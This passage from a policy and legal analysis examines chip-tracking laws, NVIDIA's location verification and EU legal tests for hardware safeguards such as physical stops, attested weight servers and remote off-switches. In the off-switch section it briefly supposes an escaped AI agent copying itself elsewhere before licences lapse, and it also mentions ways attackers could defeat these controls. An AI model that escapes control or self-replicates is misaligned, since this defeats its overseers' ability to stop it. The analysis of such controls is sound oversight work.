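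The House text of the defence bill followed on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The article does not identify these as the Chip Security Act, and the House had not yet voted. It also cites a former White House official who said the bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. That would address remote use by a customer in China of a chip that never leaves Malaysia, which location checks cannot prevent.

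### NVIDIA's software and the argument over kill switches

The chip industry has opposed compulsory tracking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA had privately said it could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine.

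NVIDIA's product is better evidence than Foster's recollection. At the end of November, the company said it would require non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits. According to Patience, the software already tracks more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

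NVIDIA has not announced a start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Frankfurt from Beijing, but not a data centre in Singapore from one just across the border in Malaysia. Fleet Intelligence still weakens the claim that location verification is infeasible, at least where the customer cooperates. It is weaker evidence that verification would work if the customer tampered with the software or the network.

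NVIDIA's strongest public objection is to a different device, the built-in kill switch. The company's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," and it argued in 2025 that a kill switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. The security argument is sound, since an attacker who stole the signing key could also use the switch.

The bill's supporters reply that it requires no such thing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

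This reply answers the slogan, but the advocacy group goes too far when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause only establishes that the bill does not require them. A manufacturer could still build one voluntarily, and a later law could demand it. The two sides agree on more than the slogan suggests, since neither wants this bill to impose a kill switch. They disagree over compulsory location verification, which adds some risk of attack but does not give anyone control over whether the chip runs.

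### Why export control is easier to frame

The American mandate is easier to write than the EU clause on compute meters because a violation is simpler to define. An export licence allows a chip to go to a particular customer or country, so finding one chip elsewhere can prove a violation. A product-safety law would have to connect the chip to a harm, but an accelerator in a rack is no more dangerous than any other computer. The danger depends on the model, its safeguards and the people who use it.

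Export control also reaches the companies that design the chips. A chip maker that needs permission to export can lose that permission if it doesn't install the mechanism. The AI Act's main sanctions instead fall on model developers, who cannot redesign the chips they buy.

The US bill's purpose is also politically simpler. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman opening the hearing with the words "our national security was jeopardized". Supporters can also present the control as good for trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that officials could approve more exports if they could check where the chips went. A compute meter offers European buyers no comparable benefit.

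The EU could not simply copy this approach. It has its own export controls, but it imports nearly all its advanced AI chips, so a condition on exports would cover few of them. It would have to regulate chips entering the Union and explain what risk the control reduces there. Location would also be the wrong thing to measure for most AI Act purposes, since a model trained in an authorised data centre can be as dangerous as one trained elsewhere.

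American law might bring location controls to Europe before EU law does. The committee text covers chips exported to any foreign country, including EU members, and NVIDIA's requirement for non-US neoclouds appears to include European ones. A data centre in Frankfurt could have to prove its chips' location to the US Commerce Department while no EU authority had a right to the same information. An EU law giving European authorities access to those reports would be much easier to carry out than one requiring a new circuit, but the reports would show only where the chips are.

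## The legal tests a hardware mandate would have to pass

Even if Parliament and the Council passed a law requiring off-switches in AI chips, the EU courts could annul it if it had no basis in the treaties, went further than necessary or breached fundamental rights. Similar limits apply to the Commission when it adopts technical rules or sends an order to one company. Fines must also be based on a clear rule. The EU has also promised its trading partners to avoid unnecessary technical barriers to trade.

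### A basis in the treaties

The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. A hardware mandate would probably rely on the same article.

The Court of Justice limited this power in Tobacco Advertising (C-376/98, 2000), when it annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising. According to the text reproduced by CVCE, an archive on European integration, the Court held that legislators have no general power to regulate the market. A measure must genuinely aim to improve how the market works. If its purpose is to prevent future barriers to trade, those barriers must be likely.

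The Court accepted that a ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines could help magazines circulate, since more and more countries were restricting such advertising. It rejected the same argument for parasols and ashtrays in cafés, because banning advertisements on them did not help trade in them. The directive also did not guarantee that products that complied with it could move freely between countries.

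*Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a directive that tightened controls on semi-automatic firearms. The Czech government argued that the directive's real aim was to fight crime and terrorism, and that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. The Court upheld the directive. It held that if a law meets the conditions of Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, safety can be a decisive factor in its content, and legislators may even ban a product. They may also adapt a law that already harmonises a market when new dangers appear. The Court did not rule separately on Article 4(2), but its decision means that a security motive does not by itself put a product rule outside the EU's internal market powers.

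An amendment about AI systems therefore starts from a strong position, because the AI Act already harmonises the rules for them. The Act does not harmonise the rules for chips, so supporters of a law on accelerators would have to show that national rules on chips differ, or soon will, in ways that obstruct trade.

A measure can also be justified in substance and still fail on its legal basis. In March 2024, Agence Europe reported that the Court had found compulsory fingerprints in identity cards compatible with privacy and data protection, but had declared the regulation invalid because legislators had used the wrong treaty article. The correct one required unanimity among governments. A hardware mandate aimed mainly at espionage or defence could fail for the same reason.

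### Proportionality and the evidence behind a law

A proportionate measure is suitable for achieving a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary, and imposes burdens that are not excessive compared with that aim. When legislators make political, economic and social choices that involve complex assessments, the Court of Justice of the European Union annuls a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The measure does not have to be the only or best one possible. The Court took this approach in the Vodafone case in 2010, when it upheld EU limits on mobile roaming charges.

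The existence of a software alternative is therefore a much weaker objection to a new law than to a claim that existing law already requires hardware. If a second computer can stop the pumps as safely as a relay, Article 14 of the AI Act does not require the relay. But legislators could still pass a law requiring relays, for example because inspectors can check them more easily.

They would need evidence for that choice. In the firearms case, the Court of Justice held that legislators must be able to show the basic facts on which they relied. The Commission had not done a formal impact assessment, but it had an evaluation of the old directive, nine studies and consultation results, which the Court considered enough.

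Legislators failed this test in a case about the Mobility Package, a set of road transport laws. *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package* (2024) reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled a duty to return trucks to their company's base every eight weeks. Parliament and the Council had not shown that they had enough information to assess whether the duty was proportionate. The duty had not been in the Commission's original proposal. An off-switch clause added to Chips Act 2.0 during negotiations would risk annulment for the same reason.

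The case also helps supporters of hardware mandates. Lawyers Week's *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package* lists an earlier deadline for installing second-generation smart tachographs among the disputed rules. IRU's *EU’s highest court weighs in on road transport Mobility Package* (2024) reports that the Court upheld every contested provision except the one on returning vehicles. The Court therefore accepted an accelerated duty to install a physical device that monitors compliance.

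Proportionality also shapes the AI Act. Teichmann links it to the Act's risk tiers, in which duties increase with the danger of the use. Some provisions also have their own exceptions. Article 14(5), for example, requires two people to confirm a match made by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, except in policing or border control where this requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

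Teichmann adds that weighing AI's benefits against risks to rights requires political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis. Judges therefore have a reason to give elected legislators more discretion than they give an authority ordering one company to fit a device.

### Fundamental rights

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life (Article 7), personal data (Article 8), the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and property (Article 17). Under Article 52(1), a law may limit these rights if it respects their essence, serves a recognised public interest and is proportionate.

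Businesses have relatively weak protection. In Sky Österreich (C-283/11, 2013), the Court held that public authorities may impose many kinds of restrictions on the freedom to conduct a business if they do so in the public interest. A duty to build a circuit into new products is an ordinary restriction of this kind.

A mandate would be harder to justify for equipment that a company already owns. The Charter allows the law to regulate how people use their property, but anyone who loses it in the public interest must receive fair compensation. The Court of Justice found that the firearms directive did not itself expropriate existing owners, partly because member states could let them keep their weapons. A rule limited to new accelerators would be similarly safe from a claim of expropriation. If a law made chips already in data centres unusable, their owners could argue that it had in effect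 taken their property.

Judges review serious interference with privacy more strictly. In Digital Rights Ireland (C-293/12 and C-594/12, 2014), the Court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about nearly everyone's communications. By contrast, the fingerprint rule required two fingerprints to be stored on the card itself, according to the EU fundamental rights agency's entry *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (FRA, 2024). A log that stays inside a robot until an inspector reads it is therefore easier to defend than a chip that continuously reports its activity to an authority.

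### Clear duties and foreseeable fines

EU law must be clear enough for people to know what it requires of them. In Könecke (117/83, 1984), the Court held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The Commission therefore cannot fine a company for lacking a device unless the company could have foreseen from the rules that it needed one.

Regulators can still impose fines under broad terms such as "adequate". In Evonik Degussa (C-266/06 P, 2008), the Court accepted that a rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it. Under Article 14, a company could foresee a fine for leaving a pumping station without any working stop, but not for choosing a reliable second computer instead of a relay.

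Companies have less protection against a change in the law. They can rely on legitimate expectations only if the authorities gave them precise assurances and a prudent business could not have foreseen the change. A chip maker that designed its products around the current rules could ask for a transition period but could not insist that the rules stay the same.

### Trade law and the choice between performance and design

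The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers compulsory rules on the characteristics of goods. Under Article 2.8, governments must base such rules on performance instead of design "wherever appropriate". For example, a performance rule would require the pumps to reach a safe speed within ten seconds of a controller failure, while a design rule would require the controller to have a relay. Article 2.2 forbids rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security.

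A performance rule can still require hardware in practice. Suppose a law required that the operator be able to reach a safe state after every programmable component has failed. A second computer would not comply because it is also programmable, so manufacturers would have to use a relay, a mechanical valve or something similar. Legislators who want a physical safeguard can therefore specify the failure it must survive and leave the choice of device to manufacturers.

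Companies generally cannot ask an EU court to annul a law for breaching WTO rules. Another government would have to bring a dispute, and the WTO's appeal body stopped functioning in December 2019. Trade law is therefore more likely to influence how the EU words a mandate than to overturn it.

### A physical stop for critical infrastructure

No EU court has ruled on any of the three measures below, so the likely results are assessments and not settled law.

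Suppose Parliament and the Council amend Article 14 to require an independent physical stop on every high-risk AI controller for critical infrastructure. The stop would have to work even if the controller failed completely.

Supporters of the amendment could point out that a failed controller can flood streets or cut off a hospital, and that a physical stop is old, cheap and easy to test. Providers of these systems assess their own products. An inspector who visits later can check a physical stop in minutes, but might need weeks to establish that two pieces of software cannot fail together. The legal basis is also sound, because the amendment would adapt existing rules on a product that companies sell across borders.

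Opponents could reply that some stations do not need the device. In the pumping station, a drive that slows down when it loses the controller's signal already protects the pipe, which an abrupt cut-off could burst. The law would then make some companies pay for equipment that adds no protection or creates a new danger.

The Court would probably uphold the measure. The objection shows that a uniform rule would fit some sites badly, as most safety rules do, but that does not make the measure manifestly inappropriate. It would be more likely to survive a challenge if it specified the result the stop must achieve, allowed a handover to a simpler controller, and exempted sites where another physical safeguard already prevents the harm.

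### Protected servers for model weights

The second measure would require providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to encrypt the model weights, keep the decryption keys in protected hardware, and release those keys only to servers that had passed remote attestation.

The main argument for requiring hardware protection against model theft is that theft is irreversible, and fining the developer does not help the people the thief harms. Suitable servers are on sale, and the code of practice already lists both kinds of protection. Although the likely thieves include foreign intelligence services, the firearms judgment suggests that a security motive would not invalidate a rule about models on the EU market.

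The best argument against the measure is that it would tie developers to a technology with a history of security failures. Ansari lists attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt on SGX, Intel's technology for isolating programs on a processor. Newer designs differ, but researchers may break them too. The law could then require developers to keep using a protection that no longer works.

A uniform duty would also raise a problem of equal treatment, because EU law forbids treating different situations in the same way without an objective reason. A company that has published its weights has no secret model to protect, so making it buy the same servers as a company that sells access to one would be hard to justify.

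The measure would probably survive a legal challenge if it covered unpublished models on rented servers, especially if developers could use equivalent protection instead. It would be vulnerable if it immediately covered the largest training runs. Attestation across thousands of accelerators is still at the research stage, so legislators would struggle to show that the duty was achievable. They could avoid this problem by starting with rented servers that run finished models and extending the duty after successful trials.

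### A remote off-switch in every accelerator

The third measure would ban the sale of any AI accelerator in the EU unless a public authority could switch it off remotely, for example by refusing to renew its operating licence.

Such a switch could work against an owner who ignores fines and refuses to let inspectors in. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe, supporters could also invoke the precautionary principle, which Teichmann says underlies the Act's outright bans. In a 1998 case on the export of British beef (C-157/96), the Court held that EU institutions may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but the General Court added in Pfizer (T-13/99, 2002) that the risk cannot be purely hypothetical.

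The switch would cover too much and miss important cases. It would be in chips used to forecast the weather or sort holiday photos, although the AI Act imposes few or no duties on most such uses. It would also be in chips that defence ministries buy, so governments could object that an EU authority controlled equipment they need for national security. But it would not reach accelerators that companies had already bought or keep abroad.

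It might also work slowly, because licences in Petrie's design would last for days. If each licence lasted seven days and renewals were spread evenly over the week, a chip would run for an average of three and a half days after the authority stopped renewing licences. That is too slow to contain an escaped agent, which could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

Less intrusive measures exist. According to Ansari, cloud companies already routinely suspend customers' accounts or restrict their access to accelerators. Requiring these companies to verify the identity of large customers would make this more effective. These measures miss split workloads and developers with their own data centres, but those gaps would at most justify a switch for a few very large sites, not for every chip.

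In this form, the measure would probably fail. Its internal-market purpose is doubtful, and without a working prototype, legislators would have little evidence that it was suitable. A law would have a better chance if it covered only the largest clusters and allowed a shutdown only in a defined emergency, with rapid review by a judge. Legislators would still need successful trials and a convincing link to the internal market before adopting it.

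| Test | Physical stop | Protected servers | Remote off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Strong | Strong for models on the EU market | Doubtful |
| Proportionality | Likely to pass | Likely to pass for rented servers; doubtful for the largest training runs | Likely to fail |
| Fundamental rights | Minor limit on business freedom | Minor, if attestation reports contain no user data | Serious limits on business and property; possible effects on privacy |
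| Legal certainty | Law must define a safe state | Law must say which attestation reports count and what happens after a security flaw | Law must list the precise grounds for a shutdown |
| Trade law | Easier to defend as a performance rule | Rules on services may matter more than those on goods | Hard to defend as a design rule for all chips |

### A central switch as a target and a political lever

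The most serious policy objection to an off-switch is that it concentrates power. Keys could be stolen, an attacker who disabled the licensing service could eventually stop lawful chips, and a government that controlled the service could threaten to shut down another country's data centres.

One reply is to divide control among several governments. Ansari describes proposals that would require all or a majority of them to approve a licence, though nobody has worked out in detail how governments would share the power to disable chips. The choice between unanimity and a majority is crucial. If five governments must all sign every renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing, so five states hold that power instead of one. If any three signatures are enough, no single government can stop the chips, and a thief needs three keys to issue a false licence.

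Majority control answers much of the objection about foreign pressure, but a failure in the shared software could still affect every chip at once. A cut-off installed by the owner of a single data centre avoids this danger. An authority can order the owner to use it, but no one outside the building has an electronic connection to it. This works only if the owner obeys or inspectors can enter the building, which is a reasonable assumption for most companies in the EU.

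### Locking in today's technology

A law that names a device may still require it after engineers have found something better. This risk is greatest for security hardware. Ansari notes that when an encryption method built into a circuit becomes outdated, the only remedy may be to replace the hardware. An accelerator that could run for ten years might therefore have an off-switch that attackers can defeat after five years.

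Performance rules reduce this problem, as do chips that let the manufacturer update most of their security functions. Legislators can also set a date by which they must review the requirement. The objection is much weaker for relays and mechanical valves, whose technology changes slowly. For these devices, a fixed requirement may even help, since manufacturers can design a product once and inspectors know what to look for.

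### The burden on small companies

Testing and certification cost roughly the same however many products a company sells. If they cost €200,000, that adds €20 per controller for a company that sells 10,000 and €2,000 per controller for one that sells 100. A mandate could therefore push small manufacturers out of the market even if the device itself is cheap.

EU law requires legislators to keep burdens on businesses to a minimum and in proportion to the aim, and impact assessments should pay particular attention to small companies. But exempting small companies from the physical stop would be a mistake, because their controllers can burst the same water main as a large company's. Free test methods, subsidised assessments or more time would be better. Article 99(6) of the AI Act already caps a small company's fine at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while the cap for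 larger companies is the higher of the two.

Protected servers would add modest costs for a large laboratory, and a small developer can rent them from a cloud company. However, if the 10^25 threshold stays where it is, the duty to use them will reach many companies whose models are no longer among the most capable. The code of practice has an exemption for models weaker than one that anyone can download, and a similar exemption here would spare those companies.

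### Surveillance of users

Controls in chips could become a way to monitor the people who use the chips. The risk depends on what data leave the device. A physical stop need not send any data, and an attestation report identifies a server and its software but need not include users' questions or the model's answers.

An off-switch is harder to reconcile with privacy. In Petrie's design, the chip sends out only a random number, so the licensing body learns nothing about the chip's calculations. But to stop one company's chips and leave the rest running, the licensing body must know which company each license renewal request comes from. The pattern of renewals would then show when each company's chips were in use. If the mandate covered the accelerators in laptops and phones, the renewals could also reveal when individuals used their own devices.

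Legislators could restrict the duty to data centres, ban any other use of the records and require their deletion after a short period. These limits would answer most of the objection for chips that companies own, but they would not justify including personal devices. One laptop contributes almost nothing to training a large model, and its licence requests could reveal a good deal about its owner.
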